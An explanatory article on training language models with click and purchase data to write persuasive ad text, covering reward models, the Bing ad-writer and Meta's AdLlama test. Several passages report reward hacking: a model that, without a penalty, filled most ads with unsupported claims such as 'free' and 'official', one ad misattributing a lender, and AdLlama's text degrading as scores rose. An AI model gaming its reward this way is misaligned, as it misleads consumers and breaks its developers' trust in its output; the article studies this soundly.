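# Training language models on clicks and conversions to write persuasive text

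## How a click or a purchase becomes a training signal

Advertising platforms, publishers and researchers train language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, on records of which ads people clicked, which headlines they opened, and which e-mails led them to buy or donate. The model then writes new text of the same kind. The practice grew out of ad-text generation, in which early programs put keywords into fixed templates. From 2019, researchers trained neural networks to write ads that would score well on clicks. *Natural Language Generation for Advertising* (Murakami, Hoshino and Zhang, 2023) reviewed 24 papers, 21 of them with authors from industry, and described the task as writing text attractive enough to persuade an audience to click.

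In the broad sense, a message persuades when it changes what a person believes, wants or does, and getting a click is a modest example. It is an open question how broadly a model learns to persuade when its developers reward it for clicks or sales. It is also unclear whether the methods, data or trained models are used in general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. Both answers depend on what the training signal contains.

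### From one showing to a score

*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) uses a bookstore as its example of an advertiser. The store writes a line inviting people to spend the weekend with a new book, adds an image, and tells Meta, Facebook's owner, whom it wants to reach and what it will pay. Whenever someone in that audience could see an ad, Meta holds an auction among the ads competing for the spot. Meta weighs each bid together with its prediction of how likely the person is to do what the advertiser wants, so the highest bid does not automatically win.

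If the bookstore wins, the person sees the ad, which counts as one impression. The person may click, and some time later may also buy a book. The purchase is a conversion, which means any action the advertiser wants, such as a purchase, a sign-up or a donation. The click-through rate, or CTR, is clicks divided by impressions. In the example on Google's *Clickthrough rate (CTR)* help page, 5 clicks on 100 impressions give a CTR of 5%. Conversion rate is defined less consistently. Google's *Conversion rate* page divides conversions by interactions with the ad, such as clicks, whereas Jiang and colleagues divide by impressions. If 3% of impressions lead to a click and 2% of clicks lead to a sale, the conversion rate is 2% per click but 0.06% per impression.

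A sale may come days after the ad and on a different website, so somebody has to decide which ad gets the credit, a step called attribution. *Making Sense of Private Advertising* (2025) works through an example in which the most recent impression from the same campaign gets the credit. The ad network then adds up the credited conversions for each ad, and the advertiser moves its money toward the ad with more of them. Other rules credit only the last click, or split the credit among the first ad, the last ad and those in between. Whatever the rule, the bookstore's line ends up with totals for impressions, clicks and credited sales.

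### From scores to a trained model

The simplest way to use such numbers is supervised fine-tuning. A developer picks texts that did well and trains the model to imitate them by making each successive word more probable. The method needs only good examples, but it treats them all as equally good and doesn't show the model weaker texts.

A preference pair adds the comparison. It consists of two texts for the same task and a label for the one that did better, here the one with the higher CTR. From many such pairs a developer can train a reward model, a second model that reads a text and returns a score. The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model. Write $x$ for the task (say, the bookstore's original ad), $y_1$ and $y_2$ for two versions of the text, and $r(x,y)$ for the score. Then

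$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give each text a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the recorded winners come out as probable as possible, which in practice means minimizing the average of $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{winner}} - r_{\text{loser}})$.

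The formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding ten points to the score of every version of the bookstore's ad changes nothing, so a score is not a predicted CTR and cannot be used to compare a bookstore's ad with a dentist's. In this basic form, the formula also ignores how much better one text did than another, so a narrow win counts as much as a large one. Even so, when Jiang and colleagues trained a model to predict CTR directly, it was worse at ranking similar texts.

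Next comes reinforcement learning. The language model writes candidate texts, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring texts more likely. No member of the public sees these drafts; the reward model stands in for the audience. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big]$$

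Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model it started from, which is usually the product of supervised fine-tuning. The first term is the average score of the texts that $\pi$ writes. The second is a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for moving away from the starting model. It uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability $\pi$ gives a text and the probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives it, averaged over the texts that $\pi$ writes. The divergence is zero if the two models behave identically and grows as they become more different.

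The penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only on texts similar to those it was trained on. It also keeps the output varied, since a model trained only to maximize the score might write the same ad over and over. The result depends heavily on $\beta$. The optimal solution multiplies the starting model's probability for each text by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. If one text scores one point higher than another, its probability relative to the other therefore increases by a factor of about 2.7 when $\beta$ is 1, and about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1. When $\beta$ is small, minor errors in the scores determine what the model writes.

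Raising the score by exploiting flaws in the measure is called reward hacking. When Meta trained its ad-writing model, this happened even with the penalty in place. Past a certain point, the score kept rising while the text became repetitive or irrelevant. The penalty is even less effective against errors that look normal. Murakami and colleagues discuss ad generators that add attractive but untrue phrases such as "free shipping". Real ads use that phrase so often that a model inserting it drifts very little and incurs almost no penalty.

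Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization, which optimizes the same objective without a separate reward model. They rewrote the score as $\beta$ times the logarithm of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, plus a term that cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula compares two texts for the same task, so the language model can learn from the pairs directly. Developers of general-purpose assistants also use these methods, but usually with data from people who compare two answers, not from whether readers click.

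### Why raw click-through rates mislead

Restaurant ads and real-estate ads draw clicks at different rates whatever their wording, as do ads with different images or positions on the screen. A model trained on raw click-through rates across all ads would learn the vocabulary of whichever businesses' ads get the most clicks. The effect of wording can be isolated only by comparing texts that ran with everything else held fixed, so the pairs for Meta's model came from ads that shared an image, a title and targeting settings, and differed only in the body text.

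Two ads with the same settings can still reach different parts of their target audience, because the platform's predictions depend on each ad's content. Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, call this divergent delivery. They ran recruiting ads for the City of Detroit on Facebook, all aimed at the same audience. Women made up 52.2% of the people who saw the ads for domestic violence officers and 47.4% of those who saw the ads for patrol officers.

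A skew in who sees each ad can reverse the result of a test. Braun and Schwartz imagine a landscaper who tests an ad about beauty against an ad about saving water. With invented numbers, keen gardeners might click the beauty ad 5% of the time and the water ad 4%, while everyone else clicks them 2% and 1% of the time. The beauty ad does better with both groups. But if gardeners are a fifth of those who see the beauty ad and four fifths of those who see the water ad, the overall click-through rates are 2.6% and 3.4%, and the training data labels the water ad as the better text.

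The problem is common on Meta's platforms. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) examines 181,890 A/B tests, in which Meta randomly assigns people to be eligible for one version of a campaign or another. It compares 86 characteristics of the people who actually saw each version. In 22% of these comparisons, the two audiences differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a meaningful gap. Burtch and colleagues, most of whom work for Meta, regard this as the system working as intended, since an advertiser wants to know how an ad will perform with the audience the algorithm finds for it. They also report that the imbalance disappeared when advertisers gave both versions identical settings and fixed the placement by hand. Few advertisers do this. Burtch and colleagues found 20 such tests,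 besides one they set up themselves.

The pairs can teach a model about wording only to the extent that similar audiences saw both texts. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference in CTR within a pair directly to the body text. But the tool that produced their pairs also searches for the version that best engages the audience, so some of the difference may come from who saw which text.

### How little one ad's record contains

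The other difficulty is chance. Suppose one text has a true CTR of 3.1% and another 3.3%, roughly the gap between advertisers using Meta's older and newer ad-writing models. Meta required a text to have at least 2,000 impressions before it could enter a pair. At that minimum, the two texts would average 62 and 66 clicks, but each count would vary by about 8 from chance alone, and the gap between them by about 11. The better text would get more clicks only about 64% of the time, so roughly one label in three would be wrong.

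Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, give the rule of thumb for how much data a reliable comparison takes. For two rates near $p$ that differ by $\delta$, each version needs about

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2} = \frac{16 \times 0.032 \times 0.968}{0.002^2} \approx 124{,}000$$

impressions. That buys an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. The formula assumes that every impression is independent of the others, which fails when the same person sees an ad several times. Zhou and colleagues, who work at Apple, describe an experiment that the standard formula sized at one week and that needed four once they allowed for repeat visits.

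A reward model can tolerate many random label errors because they point both ways and largely cancel over millions of pairs. Errors from divergent delivery may not cancel, because if the platform regularly shows one style of ad to people who click a lot, the reward model will learn that the style works. Uneven exposure also adds noise, since a text shown only a few times can have a very high or very low CTR by chance. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) identifies this noise as one of the main obstacles to learning from live clicks.

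Purchases are much harder to learn from than clicks. If 2% of clicks lead to a sale, 62 and 66 clicks yield 1.2 and 1.3 sales, or about one per version. The same rule of thumb now requires about 6.4 million impressions for each version. The amount people spend is noisier still. In *Measuring the Effects of Advertising*, Lewis, Rao and Reiley drew on 25 large experiments at Yahoo, where the standard deviation of purchases was typically ten times the average. In their example, customers spend an average of $7 over two weeks, with a standard deviation of $75, and a profitable campaign raises that average by 35 cents. A test on 200,000 customers would miss that effect 74% of the time.

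So developers train on clicks even when the goal is sales. Jiang and colleagues use click-through rate as a proxy for conversion rate per impression because, they say, conversions are too sparse. Some later systems try to use both clicks and conversions. *RELATE* (2026), an ad-writing system, includes conversion rate in its reward, along with the quality and diversity of the text.

### Clicking, buying and being persuaded

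People sometimes click on a product mainly because they noticed it, so a click is an imperfect sign that they want it. Nguyen (2026), in *Contextual Visual Distinctiveness in Online Product Search*, analyzed more than 800,000 searches at an online retailer and compared each product with itself across different pages of results. Shoppers were more likely to click a product when nothing else on the page looked much like it. But the extra clicks led to purchases 5–7% less often than other clicks did, and total buying from the page did not measurably change. The study looked at pictures, not wording, but a loud headline might have the same effect.

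People also click out of curiosity, which clickbait headlines exploit by withholding their point. A click can also mean that the ad was relevant, which is how Google interprets a high click-through rate. Or the person may have already meant to buy. Lewis and colleagues cite research on people who searched for "ebay shoes", who were very likely to buy shoes on eBay however much eBay advertised. And sometimes the ad did change the person's mind. Each of these cases adds one identical click to the record.

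Training on clicks also fails to reward a model for text that persuades people to buy without clicking. In one of the Yahoo experiments, on about 1.6 million customers of a large retailer, Lewis and colleagues report that an estimated 78% of the ads' effect on sales came from people who saw the ads but never clicked them.

Counting conversions instead of clicks filters out much of the idle curiosity, because a person who converts has spent money or handed over their details. But a conversion does not show that the ad caused it. To measure the ad's effect, an experimenter needs a lift test, which withholds the ad from a randomly chosen group and counts how many of them convert anyway. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Attributed, But Not Incremental*, made this comparison at TikTok, where the conversion was a new user joining. In the eight results they report separately, the number of new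 users credited to paid ads was about three to four times the number the ads had actually brought in (179% to 334% higher).

Comparing two texts removes part of this problem. If both reach similar people, those who would have bought anyway appear in both counts, so the difference between the counts comes from the wording. A model trained on well-matched pairs of texts compared by clicks therefore learns to persuade, in the narrow sense of getting people to click who otherwise would not have. The attribution rule can distort the comparison when the measure is purchases. If a sale counts only when it follows a click, a text can win by drawing clicks from customers who were already going to buy.

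Even a clean lift test measures what people did, not what they came to believe. Advertisers sometimes study beliefs by surveying people who saw a campaign and people who did not, but the click and purchase logs used for training don't include this information. The logs record a sale the same way whether it followed from an accurate price or a false claim.

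## Search ads at Microsoft Bing, 2019 to 2021

Some of the first programs that learned to write ads from predicted clicks were developed in search advertising, about three years before ChatGPT. A search engine shows ads beside its results when a query matches keywords that advertisers have bid on. Each ad links to a landing page, the web page that opens when someone clicks the ad. Microsoft, which runs Bing, had millions of landing pages paired with human-written ads, plus logs of which ads users clicked.

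Hughes, Chang and Zhang, in *Generating Better Search Engine Text Advertisements with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), treated ad writing as summarization. Their model took a landing page as input and wrote an ad. It was a recurrent neural network, an older design that processes text one word at a time. The model first learned from existing ads, and reinforcement learning then trained it to write ads with a higher predicted CTR. A second model predicted the CTR. It served as the reward model, but estimated clicks directly instead of comparing pairs of texts.

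### Rewarding an ad for beating the default

A predicted CTR makes a poor reward by itself. Almost every ad has some chance of a click, so almost every ad would earn a positive reward. Training needs a baseline to compare each ad with. Hughes and colleagues used self-critical training, in which the baseline is the model's own default output, the text it produces by choosing the most probable word at every step. Kamigaito, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of Generating Texts for Search Engine Advertising*, write the quantity to minimize as

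$$L = \big(r(\hat y) - r(y^s)\big)\sum_t \log P(y^s_t \mid y^s_{<t},\, x)$$

where $x$ is the input, $\hat y$ is the default ad, $y^s$ is an ad the model wrote by sampling words at random according to their probabilities, and $r$ is the reward. Suppose the bookstore's default ad has a predicted CTR of 3% and a sampled ad has 4%. The bracket is negative, so making $L$ smaller means making the sampled ad more probable. Had the sampled ad scored 2%, training would have made it less probable. Both ads are for the same store, so the store's general popularity largely cancels out. At Amazon, Kanungo, Negi and Rajan, in *Ad Headline Generation using Self-Critical Masked Language Model*, applied the technique to headlines that advertise several products at once.

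The 2019 ads were not good enough to use. In *Reinforcing Pretrained Models for Generating Attractive Text Advertisements*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2021) note that raters had marked more than 15% of them as nonsense, broken or bad, and that Hughes and colleagues had run no online experiment to see whether real users would click more. Wang and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft Research Asia and Microsoft Advertising, rebuilt the method as a baseline for their own. The baseline produced ads such as "Veterinary Practice Loans - We're on Lexus of Plano", and their judges found 69% of its ads acceptable.

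### Three phases of training

Wang and colleagues started from UniLM, a language model that Microsoft had already trained on general text such as Wikipedia. This first phase of training taught the model grammar and vocabulary. The version they used had 12 layers and on the order of 100 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. In the second phase, supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to write ads from landing pages by imitating about 6 million human-written examples. Some advertisers produce huge numbers of ads from one template, so the researchers kept at most 3,000 from any one website.

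The third phase was reinforcement learning on clicks. Wang and colleagues used a click model in place of live users, because they expected people to see too many bad drafts and abandon the search engine before the ad-writing model improved. The click model estimated the probability of a click from the landing page, the ad and, in one version, the user's query. They trained it on 207 million logged showings of human-written ads. Users click more on ads at the top of the page, so the click model also took the ad's position as an input, and during reinforcement learning it scored every draft as if it were in first place.

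The click model had an AUC of 0.832 on records held back for testing, meaning it scored a random clicked showing higher than a random unclicked one 83% of the time. The two showings usually come from different advertisers, whose ads draw clicks at different rates regardless of wording, so the AUC reflects the effect of wording less than it seems to. Wang and colleagues did not report how well the model ranked two ads for the same page, which is the comparison reinforcement learning relies on.

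### What counted as harm

The aim was to make ads more attractive "without hampering user experience". In practice Wang and colleagues guarded against three things: exposing users to bad drafts during training, ads that read as gibberish, and attractive claims that the advertiser had never made. The simulated audience dealt with the drafts. For the other two they added terms to the reward:

$$R = R_{\text{click}} + \lambda_h R_{\text{human}} + \lambda_c R_{\text{cons}}$$

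$R_{\text{click}}$ is the predicted probability of a click, so it can't exceed 1. $R_{\text{human}}$ gives a point for every token (a word or piece of a word) that matches the human-written ad for the same page. This keeps drafts close to the human-written ads that the click model learned from, much as the KL penalty keeps later models close to their starting point. With $\lambda_h$ at 0.1 and an average ad of about 29 tokens, an exact copy of the human ad would earn about 2.9 points from this term, far more than $R_{\text{click}}$ can add.

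$R_{\text{cons}}$ subtracts points for certain unsupported phrases. To find them, the researchers took the most frequent words and word pairs in the ads, calculated which ones raised the predicted click rate most, and picked from those by hand. Concrete claims such as "free ship", "lowest price", "best" and any word containing a number had to appear on the landing page. Vaguer words such as "official", "luxury" and "experienced" could come from either the landing page or the human-written ad. Wang and colleagues chose weights that subtracted 0.1 points for an unsupported vague word and 0.3 for an unsupported concrete claim, so an unsupported concrete claim raised the ad's total score only if it increased the predicted chance of a click by more than 30 percentage points.

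Wang and colleagues also trained a version without the phrase penalty, and it is an early, clear case of reward hacking. The table shows results on held-out landing pages for models that were also given the user's query. The click rates are far above any real CTR because the click model's training data included only two unclicked showings for every clicked one.

| Version | Predicted click rate | Ads with an unsupported listed phrase |
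|---|---|---|
| Imitation only (UniLM) | 0.376 | 14% |
| Clicks rewarded, no phrase penalty | 0.558 | 89% |
| Clicks rewarded, with phrase penalty | 0.419 | 4% |

Without the penalty, nearly every ad contained words like "official" and "free". The penalty removed about three quarters of the predicted gain over imitation, which suggests that most of that gain came from unsupported claims. Nobody showed those ads to real users, so it is unknown whether users would have clicked that much more. The imitation-only model made unsupported claims too, though far fewer.

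The penalty applied only to violations on a list. When the model wrote without seeing a query, the penalty and the other reward terms together cut listed violations from 7.4% of ads to 0.5%, but human judges who checked the ads against the advertisers' sites found inaccurate information in 5.2%, down from 6.6%. One of the ads that Wang and colleagues present as an improvement has a problem that the list did not cover. For the query "bank america vet practice loans", the model wrote an ad titled "Bank of America Veterinary Loans", but the landing page belonged to a different lender, 1st Med Financial. A person could easily click on that ad by mistaking who was offering the loan, and the click would count as a success in the log.

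### Filling in blanks instead of writing

Reinforcement learning was also slow. A language model normally runs its full network once for every token it writes, and self-critical training needs two complete ads for each update. One round through the 6 million ads took 11 hours for imitation and about 110 hours for reinforcement learning. The updates were also noisy, because a bad word sampled early tends to spoil the rest of the ad, and training then penalizes the good words along with the bad one.

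Wang and colleagues devised Masked-Sequence Policy Gradient, which has the model fill blanks in the human-written ad for a page instead of writing a whole ad. The algorithm hides 70% of the ad's tokens at random, and the model fills every blank in a single pass, once by sampling and once by taking its most probable choice. In a bookstore's line about spending the weekend with a new book, the hidden word might be "weekend", the model's top choice "day" and the sampled word "evening". If the sampled word earns more reward than the top choice, the algorithm raises the sampled word's probability. The model fills each blank independently, so a bad guess in one doesn't affect the others.

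When the finished model has to write an ad for a new page, however, there is no human ad to lean on. To correct for the difference, the algorithm multiplies each update by

$$\beta = \frac{p}{0.3 \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{human word}] + 0.7\,p}$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model gives the word, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the word matches the human ad and 0 otherwise. This is importance sampling, which reweights examples drawn from one process to approximate examples drawn from another. A word the human did not use gets a weight of $1/0.7$, or about 1.43, while a human word with $p = 0.5$ gets 0.77. The model therefore learns new high-reward words faster than words from the human ad. The correction is approximate because it ignores that the text before each blank would also have been different.

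The time per round fell from 110 hours to 24, and the results improved. Without queries, the predicted click rate was 0.290 for ads from imitation alone, 0.291 for the word-by-word version and 0.312 for the blank-filling version.

### Judges and live traffic

Wang and colleagues then gave 1,000 ads from each model to trained judges, who averaged a year's experience rating ads and did not know which model had written which. An ad passed only if it was fluent, looked human-written, was relevant to the landing page and was accurate. Without queries, 92.9% of the new model's ads passed, against 90.9% for the model trained only by imitation. The judges also compared ads in pairs and found the new model's more attractive 51% of the time, the imitation model's 44%, and the two identical in the rest. With queries, they preferred the new model's ads by 60% to 37%.

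The live test ran for 8.8 days in Bing's Dynamic Search Ads, a service in which Microsoft produces ads from advertisers' landing pages. The ads are written in advance, so the model could not use the search query. Each arm had more than 3.5 million impressions. Adding the new model's ads to the existing pool of automatic ads brought in 1.31% more clicks and 1.68% more revenue per page of search results. Both increases were statistically significant, and Microsoft put the system into production.

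The test cannot separate the effect of reinforcement learning, which Wang and colleagues credit for the gain, from the effect of having more ads to choose from. For each landing page, Bing displayed the candidate ad with the highest predicted click probability, and the new arm added candidates to the old pool. The best ad in a larger pool tends to be better, even if the added ads are no better on average. In an earlier step of the same experiment, adding ads from UniLMv2, a newer model with no click training, raised clicks by 1.63%, slightly more than adding ads from the click-trained model did. A fair test would have added the same number of ads from a model trained only by imitation.

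The test also had no arm with human-written ads. By the click model's estimate, these ads would have done better, scoring 0.371 against 0.312 for ads written without the query. Revenue here means Microsoft's income from ads, and the test did not track whether the people who clicked bought anything or found what they were looking for.

### The same idea in Japan

Japanese researchers were working on similar rewards. The conference paper *広告効果を報酬とした強化学習に基づく広告文の自動生成* (*Effect-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Ad Text Generation*) also trained a model on an estimate of how well an ad would do, and used automatic scores and human ratings to compare methods. Kamigaito and colleagues, from the Tokyo Institute of Technology and the advertising agency CyberAgent, went on to run their ads. They trained on about 714,000 examples from eight clients and mixed self-critical training with imitation. Their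 rewards were for fluency, for using the advertiser's keywords early and often, and for a prediction of the quality score, which is a rating from 1 to 10 that the ad service gives to ads it has already run.

In a three-week live test of 104 ads, professional copywriters' ads had an average CTR of 7.82%. Ads from a model trained on all the clients by imitation alone averaged 5.18%. Adding the quality-score reward, which Kamigaito and colleagues regard as equivalent to the 2019 Microsoft method, raised this to 7.01%, but using all three rewards gave only 5.53%. Training a separate model for each client by imitation gave the best automatic result, 7.98%, with ads that closely resembled the human ones. The test was small, and Kamigaito and colleagues reported no significance tests. The ad service also showed some ads several times as often as others, so the audiences may have differed. Still,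 the test gives little support to the idea that rewarding predicted performance is enough to beat a copywriter.

Kamigaito and colleagues also compared ratings of the ads with their CTR. The kinds of ad that crowdworkers rated as more fluent tended to have a higher CTR, while those they rated as more attractive tended to have a lower one. They suggest that people avoid clicking on text that looks like an ad. With only six kinds of ad to compare, this is weak evidence. At Microsoft, the judges had preferred the ads that the click model also preferred, but nobody tested whether users agreed ad by ad.

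### After 2021

The Microsoft work showed that a click-trained ad writer could run on a major search engine, and that it would generate unsupported claims unless constrained. Other researchers were already relying less on predicted clicks. *Learning to Create Better Ads* (2020) used data from Yahoo's ad platform to train a network, without a click model, to turn the losing ad in an advertiser's A/B test into the winner. According to Murakami and colleagues, two ads counted as a pair if their click-through rates (CTRs) differed by more than 10%. At Alibaba, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2022) used A/B results to train a model to favor texts with higher CTRs.

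The next systems used larger models. Jiang and colleagues describe Meta's ad writer, a large language model whose drafts are still scored by a reward model. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* trains a model on live clicks on the generated ads themselves, measured against the human-written text for the same product. *RELATE* added conversions to the reward; neither the Bing nor the CyberAgent test had recorded them.

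## Meta's AdLlama and its test on 35,000 advertisers

AdLlama is a language model that Meta trained on Facebook click records to rewrite advertisers' text. Meta tested it on about 35,000 advertisers in early 2024. Jiang and colleagues published the results in 2025 and called the test the largest study they knew of on generative AI in real-world use.

The model runs inside Text Generation, a feature of Ads Manager, the site where advertisers set up campaigns on Meta's platforms. When the bookstore's owner types a line of ad text, the tool displays several rewrites. The owner can select, edit or ignore them, or ask for more, and can run up to five texts in one ad. Meta's delivery system then selects which text each person sees.

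Meta launched the tool in November 2023 with a model trained only to imitate example rewrites. The model started from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat, Meta's general-purpose chatbot at the time. Meta generated the examples by prompting the 70-billion-parameter version with copywriters' instructions such as "make actionable" and "pose as a question". A second model also learned from rewrites by paid contractors, and neither set of examples used click data. The machine-written examples were more creative but contained more invented details, while the contractors' were often better but less varied.

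Meta made AdLlama by training the second imitation model on click data, then compared the two models. They differ only in that training, so the comparison isolates its effect better than the Bing test did, where the new model's ads also enlarged the pool.

### Seven million pairs of ads

The preference pairs came from human-written texts that advertisers had entered in an older Meta tool, which allowed several texts for one ad. Jiang and colleagues kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters that had reached the 2,000-impression minimum, and built about 7 million pairs in which only the body text differed.

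Meta's researchers named the method reinforcement learning with performance feedback, or RLPF. It adapts reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method for training chatbots, but it scores each text by whether thousands of Facebook users click on it, instead of using paid raters.

Predicting each text's click-through rate (CTR) directly worked less well than learning from pairs, probably because most of the variation in CTR has nothing to do with wording. Before the test, the advertisers' average CTR was 2.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. AdLlama raised CTR by about 0.2 points. A model can predict CTR fairly well from the type of business alone, but that doesn't help it choose between two ad texts for the same bookstore.

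### A reward model that is right 57% of the time

On pairs held back from training, the reward model gave the higher score to the text with the higher CTR about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Some of the shortfall comes from wrong labels. For texts as close as 3.1% and 3.3%, at the minimum number of impressions, only about 64% of the labels are right, so even a perfect reward model would agree with only that share. Write $c$ for the share of correct labels and $q$ for how often the reward model picks the truly better text. If the two kinds of error are independent, then

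$$0.57 = qc + (1-q)(1-c), \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = \frac{0.57-(1-c)}{2c-1}$$

$q$ is 75% if $c$ is 0.64 and 62% if $c$ is 0.8. Many of Meta's texts probably had far more than 2,000 impressions, and some pairs were surely further apart, so the true figure could be anywhere in this range or a little below it.

Jiang and colleagues then trained the language model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The model wrote rewrites for texts from a collection of about 5.5 million, and the reward model scored them. PPO compares each draft's reward with the reward it expected for that input. It makes the words of better-than-expected drafts more likely and those of worse drafts less likely. It also removes the incentive to change a word's probability by more than a set proportion in one round, often 20%, so one lucky batch can't move the model far. The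 full reward was

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \;-\; \alpha\,\text{length}(y)$$

The middle term is the KL penalty for drifting from the imitation model. Meta added the last term, which subtracts $\alpha$ points for every token, because the model tended to write overly long ads. If $\alpha$ were 0.01, 20 extra tokens would lower the score by 0.2 points, enough to cancel a lead that otherwise means a 55% chance of winning. Jiang and colleagues do not give the value of $\alpha$ they used, or say whether longer ads drew more clicks or the reward model just scored them too high.

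A reward model this weak can still help because training uses it many times. If scores and recorded click-through rates both follow a bell curve, 57% accuracy corresponds to a correlation of $\sin(0.07\pi)$, or about 0.22. Choosing the higher-scored of two drafts would then raise CTR by an average of 0.12 standard deviations, where the standard deviation is that of the recorded rates of different texts for one ad. Choosing the top-scored of 100 drafts would raise it by 0.55. Reinforcement learning doesn't literally pick from 100 drafts, but it moves the model toward the kind of text that would score highest. Scoring errors that vary randomly from draft to draft mostly cancel out over many updates. But if the reward model consistently gives slightly higher scores to texts that name the offer first, every update moves the model toward doing so.

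Accuracy also doesn't fully determine how useful a reward model is. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that training is slow when the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the texts the language model is likely to write, even if it ranks them perfectly. A much less accurate reward model that spreads its scores more widely can produce faster improvement. Their lower bound on training time grows with the inverse cube root of the variance of the scores, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises the bound tenfold. They proved the result comparing accurate and inaccurate reward models only for a simplified language model, but experiments on models with up to 8 billion parameters agreed with the theory. Meta published its reward model's accuracy but not the spread of its scores. It also measured accuracy on human-written ads, whereas training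 used scores for the language model's own drafts.

There is some evidence that 57% accuracy is close to the minimum a reward model needs to be useful for training. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), researchers trained models to write code while deliberately corrupting a share of the rewards. Error rates of 10% or 15% had little effect on performance, but performance dropped substantially at 40% and above. Meta's reward model disagreed with 43% of its test labels. That figure is not directly comparable to the study's error rates, because many of the disagreements probably came from wrong labels in the test pairs, not wrong scores.

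### Higher scores, worse text

Consistent errors in the reward model accumulate over many updates, just as gains do. This is probably why AdLlama's scores kept rising after its ads had become irrelevant or repetitive.

Meta dealt with this reward hacking by choosing a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, from before the text deteriorated. To help find the right one, it trained a second reward model on a different part of the data and used it only to monitor progress. A text that scores well because of a chance pattern in the first model's data should score lower on the second, so a widening gap between the two scores suggests reward hacking. Meta also had people compare texts on a small scale.

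The second reward model can't detect errors that both models share. If unsupported promises attract clicks throughout Facebook's records, both models will score them highly. Human judges could catch this, but Jiang and colleagues do not report what they asked the judges to look for or how many texts the judges saw.

### Ten weeks on Facebook

The A/B test ran from February 16 to April 25, 2024, with 34,849 advertisers in the United States. Meta randomly gave 17,217 of them AdLlama and the other 17,632 the second imitation model. For each advertiser, it then counted clicks and impressions in Facebook's mobile feed for all ads created during the test that aimed at an immediate response, such as a click, purchase or sign-up. The advertisers created about 640,000 text variations, including the texts they wrote themselves.

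| | Imitation model | AdLlama | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTR, adjusted for advertiser characteristics | about 3.1% | about 3.3% | +6.7% |
| CTR, unadjusted | 3.04% | 3.44% | +13% |
| Text variations per advertiser | 16.8 | 19.9 | +18.5% |

The main result is the adjusted one, an increase of 6.7% (p = 0.0296), or about two extra clicks per thousand impressions. It comes from a regression that allows for each advertiser's earlier CTR, industry, budget and experience with Meta's ad system, among other things. The regression works with the logarithm of CTR and gives AdLlama a coefficient of 0.0651, with a standard error of 0.0299. The 95% confidence interval is therefore

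$$0.0651 \pm 1.96 \times 0.0299 = [0.0065,\ 0.1237]$$

Converting from logarithms with $e^{0.0065}-1$ and $e^{0.1237}-1$ gives a range of about 0.7% to 13%. The test is good evidence that AdLlama increased clicks, but the increase could have been very small or about twice the headline figure. Other regression formulas gave similar estimates, but they all used the same data, so their agreement doesn't rule out the possibility that the random assignment happened to favor AdLlama.

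The adjusted estimate is safer than the unadjusted figures, which are each group's total clicks divided by its total impressions. The gap between the unadjusted figures is about twice as large as the adjusted estimate, possibly because the biggest advertisers in the AdLlama group already had more clickable ads. The two groups had the same average CTR before the test, but that average counts every advertiser equally, while bigger advertisers contribute far more impressions to the totals.

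Both groups had an AI tool, so the test doesn't show whether AdLlama writes better ads than people do. The 6.7% figure covers all of each advertiser's new ads, including those of advertisers who ignored the tool. Only about 26% of advertisers had created an AI-written ad between the tool's launch and the start of the test. If many continued to write their own texts, the effect on ads that used AdLlama's wording could be larger than 6.7%. Jiang and colleagues do not report how many of the ad variations came from the model.

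### Better wording or more choice

Advertisers with AdLlama may have gotten more clicks because its text was more persuasive, because they ran more versions of each ad, or both. They created 3.1 more text variations each, while the number of ads stayed about the same. According to Jon Loomer, who writes about advertising on Meta, the company shows each person the version most likely to lead to the action the advertiser wants. With more versions to choose from, the delivery system can get more clicks even if the average text is no better.

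A rough calculation suggests how much the extra choice of texts could matter. Between the tool's launch and the test, advertisers averaged about two ads and six texts, or three texts per ad. An 18.5% increase would bring that to about 3.5. If the texts' true click-through rates (CTRs) follow a bell curve, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 3.5, by interpolation, about 0.94. A delivery system that always found the best text would then gain about 1% from the extra choice if the standard deviation is 10% of the average CTR, and a little over 2% if it is 30%. On these assumptions, the extra choice explains less than half of the 6.7%, though a system that picks a different text for each person might gain more from it.

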